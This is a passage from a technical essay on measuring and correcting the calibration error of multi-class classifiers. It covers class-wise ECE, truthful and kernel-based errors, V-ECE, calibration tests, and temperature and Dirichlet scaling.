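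Absolute gaps have no equally simple correction. Noise adds its full average size to the estimate when the true gap is zero, but almost nothing when the true gap is large, because it then raises and lowers the measured gap about equally often. The amount to subtract therefore depends on the unknown true gap. Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate correction for ECE that worked well in their experiments, but they have no guarantee for it.

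### The scale of class-wise scores

Class-wise ECE has an upper limit that shrinks as the number of classes grows. Within each bin, the absolute average gap is at most the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome. For a case $i$ with true class $y_i$, these differences add up over the classes to

$$(1 - f_{y_i}(x_i)) + \sum_{j \ne y_i} f_j(x_i) = 2\,(1 - f_{y_i}(x_i)).$$

The first term is the probability missing from the true class, and the sum is the same probability, placed on the other classes. Averaging over cases and dividing by $K$ gives

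$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{class-wise}} \le \frac{2}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - f_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on average, its class-wise ECE cannot exceed 0.02 with ten classes, 0.002 with a hundred or 0.0002 with a thousand. A low value may therefore be due only to a large number of classes.

The limit also helps to spot mistakes. Kull and colleagues give a class-wise ECE of 0.1857 for a ten-class network after temperature scaling, and 0.1795 after their own method, Dirichlet calibration. To reach 0.1857, the network would have to place about 93% of its probability on wrong classes, on average, but it classified 94% of the images correctly.

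Their supplement lists 0.0478 and 0.0295 for this network, and 0.1857 and 0.1795 for a network of the same design on CIFAR-100, so the main text apparently quotes the wrong row. The CIFAR-100 values are also too high to be averages over classes, because an average over 100 classes cannot exceed 0.02. The table therefore seems to contain sums over the classes, although the printed formula divides by $K$.

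The choice between summing and averaging over classes can reverse a comparison. After temperature scaling, the sum is 0.048 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.186 for the CIFAR-100 network, so the CIFAR-10 network looks better. The averages are 0.0048 and 0.0019, which make the CIFAR-100 network look better. Neither version makes problems with different numbers of classes comparable. In TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.calibration.classwise_calibration_error*, users can choose either the sum or the mean, which is the default.

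Another problem is that an accurate classifier with 100 equally common classes gives any one class a high probability in only about 100 of 10,000 cases. Equal-width bins put nearly all the other cases in the lowest bin, where the gap is tiny. With 15 equal-count bins, each bin holds about 667 cases, so the 100 high probabilities share the top bin with more than 500 low ones. Nearly the whole useful range falls into that bin, and errors within it can cancel.

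Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001, so that more of the bins cover larger probabilities. But this also removes some dangerous errors from the score. For example, a threshold of 0.01 would exclude the earlier prediction of 0.002 for a disease that 2% of the patients had.

### Separate and pooled classes

Two other common names refer to class-wise scores. Nixon and colleagues' static calibration error, or SCE, is class-wise ECE with equal-width bins. Their adaptive calibration error, or ACE, uses $R$ equal-count bins for each class:

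$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{R}\bigl|\bar y_{j,b} - \bar p_{j,b}\bigr|.$$

Like SCE, ACE checks class-wise calibration, not whole-vector calibration.

Some measures instead put the probabilities for all classes into one set of bins. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, discuss the corresponding definition, called class-aggregated calibration, which Jiang and colleagues had proposed:

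$$\sum_{k=1}^K P(Y=k,\, f_k(X)=q) = q \sum_{k=1}^K P(f_k(X)=q).$$

Class-wise calibration implies this condition, but the converse fails because errors for different classes can cancel. Suppose a classifier predicts (0.7, 0.3) for half of the cases, where the true frequencies are (0.8, 0.2), and (0.3, 0.7) for the other half, where they are (0.4, 0.6). It understates the probability of class 1 by 0.1 in every case. Yet the classes given a probability of 0.7 occur with an average frequency of $(0.8+0.6)/2 = 0.7$, and those given 0.3 with an average frequency of $(0.2+0.4)/2 = 0.3$, so the pooled error is zero.

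Kirsch and Gal say the pooled error is equivalent to Nixon and colleagues' adaptive calibration error (ACE) "and its implementation", although the printed formula for ACE keeps the classes separate. Anyone comparing published SCE or ACE values should therefore check whether the code pools the classes or keeps them separate.

The recalibration method that looks best can depend on whether the calibration measure separates the classes. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, both with the classes pooled and with separate bins for each class. They evaluated both versions with ordinary ECE and with a variant that treats each class separately.

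| Data and measure | Before | Pooled binning | Binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ECE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE by class | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet, ECE by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Each method scores best on the measure that matches its construction. On ImageNet, the network even looks worse by ordinary ECE after binning by class. The high values in the last row are probably mostly noise, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class to divide among the bins.

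### Truthful errors

Noise also gives a developer a reason to report worse probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one forecaster reports them exactly. On a test set of 10,000 random cases with 100 equal-width bins, this forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.031, entirely from chance. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected ECE of only about 0.004, because all the cases fall in one bin. Both are calibrated, but the forecast that doesn't distinguish between cases has an expected ECE almost eight times lower.

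*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that a calibration measure should be truthful. A measure is truthful if, for any list of cases, a forecaster minimises the measure's expected value by reporting the true probabilities. Proper losses have this property for single forecasts, but the usual binned ECE does not.

ECE is flawed because a forecaster can lower its expected value just by making coarser forecasts. In a bin of $n_b$ cases, the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of positives grows like $\sqrt{n_b}$ because of noise. For four equal bins, the total difference is therefore four times that of a single bin if they are kept separate, but only twice if they are merged.

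Squaring the differences removes this advantage. For two classes, with forecasts $u_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, Lu and colleagues use

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in b}(u_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2.$$

If $p_i$ is the true probability for case $i$ and the outcomes are independent, the expected value is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_b\Bigl(\sum_{i\in b}(u_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i).$$

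The second sum is the noise. It doesn't depend on the forecasts or the bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add. The first sum is never negative and is zero for honest forecasts, so no forecasts have a lower expected error than honest ones. The proof works for any binning rule that doesn't use the outcomes. Averaging the measure over the classes gives a truthful class-wise error, and using one-hot labels gives a truthful error for the whole vector.

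With equal-count bins, the measure is the uncorrected squared binned error divided by the number of bins, so it includes the noise that the debiased estimator subtracts. For a calibrated forecaster, the measure is entirely noise, and its expected value on a random sample is the two-class Brier loss divided by $n$. This is $0.167/n$ for the perfect forecaster above and $0.25/n$ for the one who always says 0.5, so the better forecaster now has the lower error. The debiased estimate would be about zero for both.

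#### The correction for confidence

Squaring is not enough for confidence calibration, because the forecaster also chooses which class to name. Suppose there are ten classes and every case has the same true probabilities: 0.5 for class A, 0.4 for class B and 0.1 for class C. An honest forecaster names class A with confidence 0.5. The noise is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ per case, so the expected error is $0.25/n$. Another forecaster gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, and the tie-breaking rule selects class C. The confidence of 0.1 is also correct, but the expected error is lower, at $0.1 \times 0.9/n = 0.09/n$, because the named class is unlikely.

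Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong predictions, divided by $n$. If the true probability of the named class is $q$ and the confidence is correct, each case then contributes

$$q(1-q) + (1-q) = 1 - q^2,$$

which is lowest when the forecaster names the most likely class. The honest forecaster's error becomes $0.75/n$ and the other's $0.99/n$. The added term is at most $1/n$, so it disappears as the test set grows.

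#### Rankings that depend on the number of bins

Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that changing only the number of bins can reverse which networks look better calibrated. Lu and colleagues tested whether truthful errors prevent this. They trained a small image network, MobileNet, on 40 different portions of the CIFAR-100 training images and saved many versions of it during training. After temperature scaling, they measured each version on 5,000 test images.

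The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and $-1$ when one is the reverse of the other. The first three columns of numbers compare each calibration error with the share of images that the network misclassified. The last column compares the calibration ranking for 2,000 bins with the one for 5 bins.

| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins | 2,000 against 5 bins |
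|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ECE | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Squared confidence error | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Squared confidence error, corrected | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Squared class-wise error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The more accurate versions have a lower confidence ECE with 2,000 bins but tend to have a higher one with 5. The ranking of the networks by truthful class-wise error changes little with the number of bins. The corrected confidence error avoids the reversal, but its two rankings correlate only weakly, at 0.27. In a comparison across nine network designs, the correlation was 0.76 for the corrected confidence error and 0.62 for the ordinary confidence ECE, so neither ranking reversed.

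Lu and colleagues interpret the reversal as a flaw of the ordinary measures. Their interpretation is convincing for 2,000 bins, which contain an average of 2.5 images each. The ECE is then mostly noise, and the noise is greater for less confident networks, which also tend to make more mistakes. With 5 bins there is much less noise, and the negative correlation may be real, since a more accurate network can be slightly worse calibrated.

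Agreement with accuracy is therefore a poor test of a calibration measure. Lu and colleagues guarantee their rankings only for classifiers that are nearly calibrated. For those classifiers, the truthful class-wise error is essentially the Brier score divided by $Kn$, so one could rank them by the Brier score directly. The debiased squared error is more useful for measuring how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies, because it removes the noise that dominates the truthful error when calibration is good.

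## Measuring calibration error without bins, and testing for it

Binning works reasonably well for a single probability but fails quickly for whole vectors, because with ten classes most bins are empty. Methods without bins smooth over neighbouring predictions, look for a pattern in the errors, or fit a recalibration and measure how much it helps. These methods do not all measure the same quantity, partly because the exact calibration error is unstable.

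### Why the exact error is unstable

In the earlier rain example, a forecast of 0.5 every day has no calibration error. Shifting the forecasts slightly towards the outcome, to 0.51 before wet days and 0.49 before dry ones, raises the error to 0.49. A smaller shift, of one millionth, gives an even larger error of 0.499999.

In such cases, binned estimates of the error can change sharply with the number of bins. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, so the two forecasts fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.49. With fifteen bins, both forecasts fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, and the ECE is 0.

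One response is to measure the distance from calibration, the smallest average change that would make the predictions calibrated, which is at most 0.01 here. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, trace this approach to work by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues in 2023. Computing the distance directly would require a search over all calibrated classifiers, so in practice one uses a substitute, the smooth calibration error. With two classes it is

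$$\sup_w \; E\bigl[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\bigr],$$

where $w$ takes values between $-1$ and 1 and never changes faster than its input. In the rain example, $w$ can differ by at most 0.02 between the two forecasts, so the smooth error is only $0.5 \times 0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0049$.

The smooth error is never more than twice the distance from calibration. To see why, let $g$ be a calibrated classifier whose average distance from $f$ is $d$, and write

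$$w(f)(Y-f) = w(g)(Y-g) + \bigl(w(f)-w(g)\bigr)(Y-g) + w(f)(g-f).$$

The first term on the right averages to zero because $g$ is calibrated. Each of the other two is at most $|f-g|$ in size, so together they average at most $2d$. Conversely, a small smooth error guarantees that some calibrated forecast is close to $f$, though the bound is looser.

Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran's smooth ECE (2024) is a related measure that also produces a reliability diagram. It places each case's residual, $Y - f(X)$, at the predicted probability, blurs the residuals with a bell curve, and adds up the absolute values of the result. It uses the curve width that equals the resulting error. The smooth ECE of the shifted forecasts is about 0.06.

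These measures are useful for finding how small a change to the forecasts would make them calibrated, but anyone who will act on the forecasts unchanged still needs the exact calibration error.

### Kernel calibration error

Smooth calibration error is a weighted calibration error whose weight functions change slowly. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* uses a different family of weight functions, for which the largest discrepancy has an explicit formula. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two probability vectors are. An example is $k(p,q) = \exp(-\|p-q\|/\nu)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\nu$ determines how fast it falls. With one-hot labels and a second, independent case $(X',Y')$, the kernel calibration error is

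$$\mathrm{KCE} = \Bigl(E\bigl[k(f(X),f(X'))\;(Y-f(X))\cdot(Y'-f(X'))\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

If the classifier is calibrated, the residuals average zero at every prediction, and so do the products of residuals from two different cases. If it overstates pneumonia throughout some region of predicted vectors, two cases from that region tend to have residuals that point the same way, so their product is positive on average. For kernels like this one, the error is zero only if the classifier has whole-vector calibration.

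The formula doesn't contain the calibration function, so no binning is needed. Averaging the products over all pairs of different test cases gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error. Pairing a case with itself would count noise as error again, because that product is a squared length and never negative. With 10,000 cases there are about 50 million pairs. A faster but noisier version uses each case in only one pair, for 5,000 pairs in total.

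The drawback is that the kernel error is not the average gap between prediction and frequency. For the shifted rain forecasts, with Euclidean distance in the kernel, the error is 0.11 if $\nu = 0.5$ and 0.32 if $\nu = 0.05$, while the average gap is 0.49. A kernel error of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that the probabilities are off by 0.1, and values are comparable only if they come from the same kernel. The kernel error is more useful as the basis of a test.

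### The Dirichlet kernel estimator

Popordanoska and colleagues use a kernel for a different purpose, to estimate the calibration function itself. For each test case $j$, they average the labels of the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar predictions:

$$\hat r(f(x_j)) = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k_h(f(x_j), f(x_i))\, y_i}{\sum_{i \ne j} k_h(f(x_j), f(x_i))}.$$

The average distance between $\hat r(f(x_j))$ and $f(x_j)$ then estimates the whole-vector error. The weights come from the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors, with parameters $f(x_i)/h + 1$. A smaller bandwidth $h$ concentrates the weight on closer neighbours.

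If the predictions have a smooth density, the estimate converges to the true $L_p$ error as the number of cases grows. In simulations with four and eight classes, Popordanoska and colleagues found that the estimate approached the true value, while binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 cases.

The estimated error depends heavily on $h$. If $h$ is almost zero, the estimate for each case is just the label of its nearest neighbour. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives many cases vectors very close to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The average L1 distance from such a vector to a neighbour's label is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1.4 + 0.1 \times 1.8 = 1.08$, so the estimated error is more than half the maximum although the true error is zero. If $h$ is very large, every estimate equals the overall class frequencies.

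The usual method picks the $h$ that best describes where the predictions lie, by maximum likelihood, without looking at the labels. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) shows that this tends to choose a value that is far too small, and that the resulting noise inflates the error. It proposes "risk alignment" instead. With two classes, the Brier loss that $\hat r$ implies for a case is $(\hat r - f)^2 + \hat r(1-\hat r)$, and the method picks the $h$ for which this is closest to the observed loss $(y-f)^2$. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, the difference simplifies to

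$$(\hat r - f)^2 + \hat r(1-\hat r) - (y-f)^2 = (1-2f)(\hat r - y).$$

The experiments use squared differences, and risk alignment then amounts to choosing the bandwidth whose estimates best predict labels not used to compute them. Predictions near 0.5 get little weight, which is a weakness if many cases are uncertain.

In simulations with 4, 8, 16 and 32 classes, risk alignment gave the best class-wise estimates of all the methods tested. It also beat maximum likelihood at estimating whole-vector error, but the kernel estimates became less accurate as the number of classes grew. Kernel ridge regression, a smoother that needs more computation, estimated whole-vector error better.

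The results on real networks are weaker evidence because the "true" class-wise errors were computed with risk alignment, on a larger pool of data, which favors that method. For one CIFAR-10 network, estimates of the squared class-wise error were off by 0.0007 on average with risk alignment and by 0.0115 with maximum likelihood. For another network, VGG-16, risk alignment was slightly less accurate than 15 equal-width bins, despite being favored by the comparison. The study did not estimate whole-vector error on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

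Popordanoska and colleagues chose their bandwidths by maximum likelihood. They reported whole-vector L1 errors between 0.37 and 0.68 for networks that sort skin lesions into seven categories, but those values are probably too high.

### V-ECE: the loss that recalibration would remove

V-ECE avoids estimating the distance between prediction and frequency. It instead asks how much a recalibration of the predictions would reduce a proper loss:

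$$E[\ell(f(X),Y)] - \min_g E[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)].$$

The recalibration $g$ that lowers the expected loss most is the calibration function, and the reduction in loss is the calibration error for that loss. The hospital's scan classifier output 0.6 and 0.1 where the true rates were 0.40 and 0.15. Correcting these outputs lowered the Brier loss by 0.010, which is the classifier's squared calibration error. One can estimate the calibration error by fitting a recalibration on some cases and measuring how much it lowers the loss on others.

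An ordinary proper loss cannot produce the L1 or L2 error this way. When a prediction is nearly right, the excess loss typically grows with the square of the mistake, while the L1 and L2 errors grow in proportion to it. Berta and colleagues prove that no single proper loss gives either error. Their solution is to use a different loss for each original prediction. With two classes, let $u$ be the original prediction, $z$ the recalibrated one and $y$ the outcome. The loss for the L1 error is

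$$\ell_u(z,y) = \operatorname{sign}(z-u)\,(u-y), \qquad \operatorname{sign}(0)=0.$$

If the true frequency at $u$ is $c$, the expected loss is $\operatorname{sign}(z-u)(u-c)$. Its lowest value is $-|u-c|$, which every $z$ on the same side of $u$ as $c$ achieves. Keeping the original prediction has a loss of 0, so the largest possible reduction is exactly $|u-c|$. With a fitted recalibration $\hat g$, the estimate is

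$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(f(x_i)) - f(x_i)\bigr)\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr).$$

This is an average of residuals, and the recalibration supplies only their signs. The table gives the expected results under several possible recalibrations for the scan classifier, whose true L1 error is 0.08.

| Recalibrated values for 0.6 and 0.1 | Estimated L1 error | Estimated squared error |
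|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.15 (correct) | 0.08 | 0.0100 |
| 0.50 and 0.12 (too timid) | 0.08 | 0.0073 |
| 0.10 and 0.40 (far too strong) | 0.08 | −0.0580 |
| 0.50 and 0.09 (second in the wrong direction) | 0.00 | 0.0051 |

For the L1 error, only the direction of each correction matters, and a wrong direction has little effect where the classifier is nearly calibrated. For the squared error, the size of the correction matters too, and a bad recalibration can increase the loss.

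With more than two classes, the L1 estimate is exact if the recalibration moves each miscalibrated probability in the right direction, but the L2 estimate also requires the changes to be in the right proportion. For the patients who received (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when the frequencies were (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), a recalibration that changes the vector by (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) gives the exact L1 error of 0.4, but an L2 estimate of 0.245 instead of 0.283.

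The construction works for many other distances, including one that gives some classes more weight and one that ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance. With two classes, it can also split the L1 error into overconfidence and underconfidence. All of these can be computed from the same fitted recalibration.

#### Why the estimate is a lower bound

V-ECE uses cross-fitting. It divides the test cases into five parts and, for each part, fits a recalibration on the other four and computes the estimate on the part left out. Every case contributes to the estimate, but no case's label influences the recalibration applied to it.

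Once $\hat g$ is fixed, the average on fresh cases is an unbiased estimate of the expected reduction that $\hat g$ achieves. The true calibration error is the largest expected reduction that any recalibration can achieve, so the estimate does not exceed it on average.

The estimate loses this property if the recalibration is fitted and evaluated on the same cases. Suppose a calibrated classifier outputs 0.5 for 100 cases and 54 of them turn out positive. A recalibration fitted to these cases moves the prediction up, and the estimate on the same cases is 0.04. If 46 had been positive, the prediction would have moved down, and the estimate would again be 0.04. Noise inflates binned ECE in the same way. On fresh cases, the direction of the adjustment is unrelated to the outcomes, so the estimate averages zero.

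No method can entirely remove the remaining bias in estimates of the L1 error. If a classifier always outputs 0.5 and the true frequency is $\theta$, the expected value of any estimate from $n$ labels is a polynomial in $\theta$. The L1 error is $|\theta - 0.5|$, which has a corner at $\theta = 0.5$ and so is not a polynomial. The squared error $(\theta-0.5)^2$ is a polynomial, which is why the debiased estimator for squared gaps can exist.

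The bound holds on average, so a single estimate can be too high. An estimate can also be negative, in which case Berta and colleagues report zero. Reporting zero makes each such estimate more accurate but can raise the average above the true error, by at most one standard deviation of the estimate.

A low V-ECE also doesn't show that a classifier is calibrated. Testing whole-vector calibration can take exponentially many cases, and the proof uses a badly miscalibrated classifier whose data look calibrated until a predicted vector repeats. Without repeats, no recalibration method can learn anything about the miscalibration, and the L1 estimate averages zero although the true error is at least 1/3.

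#### The benchmark

Every recalibration method gives a lower bound on the calibration error, so the method with the highest estimates is usually the best. Berta and colleagues chose one that applies temperature scaling and then corrects the result with an ensemble of decision trees. The method takes about two seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop.

Comparing the estimators required classifiers with a known calibration error. The benchmark used 176 two-class classifiers and 168 with 3 to 26 classes, all trained on tabular data. For each classifier, a separate model, TabICLv2, was fitted to predict real outcomes from the classifier's probabilities. This model's outputs then served as the true frequencies, and new labels were drawn from them. The benchmark included 17 estimators for two-class classifiers and 5 for classifiers with more classes. The table shows the total absolute error of some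 of these estimators as a percentage of the total true calibration error.

| Estimator | Two classes, L1 | Two classes, squared | More classes, L1 | More classes, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 22 | 25 | 26 | 44 |
| V-ECE with temperature scaling only | 32 | 49 | 44 | 63 |
| Debiased binned error | – | 25 | – | – |
| Binned, 15 equal-count bins | 28 | 38 | – | – |
| Binned, 15 equal-width bins | 34 | 77 | – | – |
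| Beta or Dirichlet kernel | 88 | 289 | 111 | 294 |

With more than two classes, the median V-ECE estimate of the L1 error was 70% of the true value, and only 2% of the estimates were too high. The Dirichlet kernel's median estimate was 2.3 times the true value, and 98% were too high. For the squared error, V-ECE estimates were typically only about a third of the true value.

V-ECE's lead for more than two classes is limited evidence that it is better than other estimators, because four of the five estimators compared were versions of it. The fifth was the Dirichlet kernel with its bandwidth chosen by maximum likelihood, the method that the bandwidth study found to inflate the error. The comparison did not include risk alignment or kernel ridge regression.

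The "true" frequencies also come from a fitted model and may be rougher than real ones. No classifier had more than 26 classes, and none worked on images or text. Most of the two-class classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median L1 error of 0.012.

According to the paper's main text, V-ECE is significantly more accurate than the debiased binned error for two classes, but the detailed table shows a tie. The debiased estimate is therefore as good a choice for two-class squared error, and it is far simpler.

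An estimator that overestimates calibration error can still rank classifiers correctly if it overestimates all of them by the same amount. For two classes and L1 error, ordinary equal-width ECE ranked the eight classifiers on each data set better than V-ECE, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.66. With more classes, V-ECE was best, at 0.89 against 0.73 for the Dirichlet kernel.

### Testing with pseudo-labels

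An estimated error is hard to judge without knowing how large it would be by chance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend a test that simulates a calibrated classifier:

1. Compute the error on the real data.
2. Draw a new label for each case, using the predicted probabilities, and compute the error again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated errors at least as large as the real one.

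In the binned example with 1,000 cases, the confidence ECE was 0.027, while a calibrated classifier would average about 0.014. The p-value is roughly 0.025, so a test rejects confidence calibration at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

The test can reject one classifier but not another that has a larger estimated error, because chance affects the two estimates differently. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore warn against ranking classifiers by their raw error estimates.

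Their procedure also resamples the predictions before drawing labels. When this version was applied to binned ECE in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, it rejected a calibrated ten-class classifier too often. A likely reason is that resampling repeats some vectors and omits others, so the simulated data occupy fewer bins and contain less noise. Keeping the predictions fixed avoids the problem, because a calibrated classifier's real labels then come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

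Tests can use the kernel error instead. On the same simulated data, with 250 cases per data set, tests based on its large-sample distribution rejected the calibrated classifier about as often as intended and detected two miscalibrated ones well. A stricter version that makes no assumptions about the data had little power. With 250 cases and the kernel above, the estimated squared error would have to reach about 0.44, out of a maximum of 2, for this version to reject at the 5% level.

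### A likelihood test for all the classes

Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, test calibration by fitting a particular correction, which they call MCLLO. It compares each class $j$ with a baseline class $K$ and adjusts the logarithm of their odds:

$$\log\frac{g_j}{g_K} = \log \delta_j + \gamma_j \log\frac{f_j}{f_K}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,K-1.$$

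The $\delta_j$ shift the odds and the $\gamma_j$ stretch or shrink them. If all of them equal 1, the predictions don't change. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting these parameters by maximum likelihood, compared with leaving the predictions unchanged. For a calibrated classifier and a large sample, it follows a chi-squared distribution with $2(K-1)$ degrees of freedom.

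Vennos and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, with 8,000 images to fit each recalibration and 2,000 to test it.

| Predictions | Confidence ECE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.035 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| MCLLO | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| Binning | 0.025 | 0.337 |

Temperature scaling has as low an ECE as any method in the table, but the test rejects it, mainly because of its probabilities for cats and dogs. As in Kull and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, temperature scaling leaves errors in single classes that confidence ECE can miss. Vector scaling and MCLLO pass, which is less surprising because both adjust each class in much the way that the test checks.

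Vennos and colleagues describe their method as the first fully worked-out test of this kind, but the kernel tests date from 2019 and cover more kinds of miscalibration. The likelihood test can only detect errors that its correction would reduce. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The average absolute gap is 0.13, but shifting or scaling the log-odds would not improve the likelihood, so more data would not make a rejection more likely.

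### What a test result means

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with calibration, but they may be just as compatible with a serious error. The p-value of 0.133 therefore doesn't show that the recalibrated predictions are well calibrated, as Vennos and colleagues conclude it does. In their second study, on seven categories of body weight, the recalibrated predictions had an ECE of 0.073 and a p-value of 0.167. That ECE is more than three times that of the temperature-scaled predictions that failed the test, but the second study's test set had only 132 people.

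Calibration tests often miss large errors in small samples. If a classifier gives 100 patients a probability of 0.5 and the true rate is 0.6, a test at the 5% level misses the error about half the time. With a million patients, the test would almost always reject calibration even if the true rate were 0.502, a difference few users would care about. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, the versions with the best log-loss were quite consistently among those the test rejected.

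A non-rejection is more informative if the tester also reports which errors the test would have detected. The tester can estimate this by distorting the predictions by an amount that would matter to the user, drawing labels from the distorted probabilities, and counting how often the test rejects the original predictions. If it rejects them in 95% of the simulations, a non-rejection on the real data is good evidence against an error of that size and form, but it is very little evidence if the rejection rate is 20%.

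## Recalibrating a classifier to a chosen definition

Recalibration leaves the trained classifier unchanged and adds a function $g$ that corrects each predicted vector. Developers fit $g$ on labelled cases left out of training, usually by minimising log-loss or the Brier score. For any proper loss, the best possible $g$ is the calibration function, which would give whole-vector calibration. With more than a few classes there is rarely enough data to estimate this function, so every practical method restricts $g$. The restriction determines which kinds of miscalibration the method can correct, so a method that achieves calibration under one definition may not improve it under another.

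### Temperature scaling

A neural network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017, divides all the logits by one number $t$ first, so the output is $\sigma(z/t)$. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so the logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the logits. The method therefore works for any classifier that outputs a probability vector $q$:

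$$g_k(q) = \frac{q_k^{1/t}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/t}}.$$

With $t = 2$, for example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

One temperature cannot correct two classes that err in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier outputs two vectors equally often.

| Predicted vector | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) |
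| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) |

Both probabilities for class 1 are too high and both for class 2 are too low. The two vectors contain the same numbers in a different order, so any temperature gives them the same confidence. The classifier is right 80% of the time overall, so the log-loss is lowest when that confidence is 0.8, which means $t = 1$. Temperature scaling therefore leaves the classifier unchanged. The classifier already has confidence calibration, but its top-label error remains 0.1.

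### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

More flexible methods treat the classes differently. In the formulas below, $v$ and $b$ are lists of $K$ numbers, $v \odot z$ multiplies each logit in $z$ by the matching entry of $v$, and $M$ and $W$ are $K \times K$ matrices.

| Method | Formula | Parameters | With 10 classes | With 100 classes | With 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/t)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
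| Vector scaling | $\sigma(v \odot z + b)$ | $2K$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | $\sigma(Mz + b)$ | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Dirichlet calibration | $\sigma(W \ln q + b)$ | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Vector scaling can turn both vectors in the example above into exactly the true frequencies. It uses the multipliers (0.74, 1.39, 1) and shifts (−0.60, 0.90, 0), applied to the logarithms of the probabilities.

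Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration also let the score of one class depend on the probabilities of the others. Kull and colleagues fitted a Dirichlet map to a network that classifies digits in house numbers. The map raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to an 8, and 26 fewer 2s were misclassified as 8s. Unlike temperature scaling, these methods can change the predicted class, so they can raise or lower accuracy.

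The Dirichlet formula follows from an assumption about the predicted vectors. Suppose that among the cases of class $j$, the vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_i q_i^{\alpha_{ji}-1}$. If $\pi_j$ is the overall frequency of class $j$ and $B_j$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln P(Y=j \mid f(X)=q) = \ln \pi_j - \ln B_j + \sum_i (\alpha_{ji}-1)\ln q_i + \text{a term shared by all classes}.$$

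This is linear in $\ln q$, and the softmax removes the shared term. The assumption only motivates the formula, since the method can work well when the vectors have some other distribution. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix divided by $t$, and $b = 0$.

The difficulty is overfitting. A matrix for 100 classes has 10,100 parameters, and developers often have only about 5,000 cases to fit it. Kull and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the log-loss, which they call off-diagonal and intercept regularisation (ODIR):

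$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}^2 + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_j b_j^2.$$

The diagonal entries of the matrix can vary freely to correct each class, while the other entries move away from zero only if the data support it. Cross-validation on the recalibration cases sets the strengths $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

### One network, two tests

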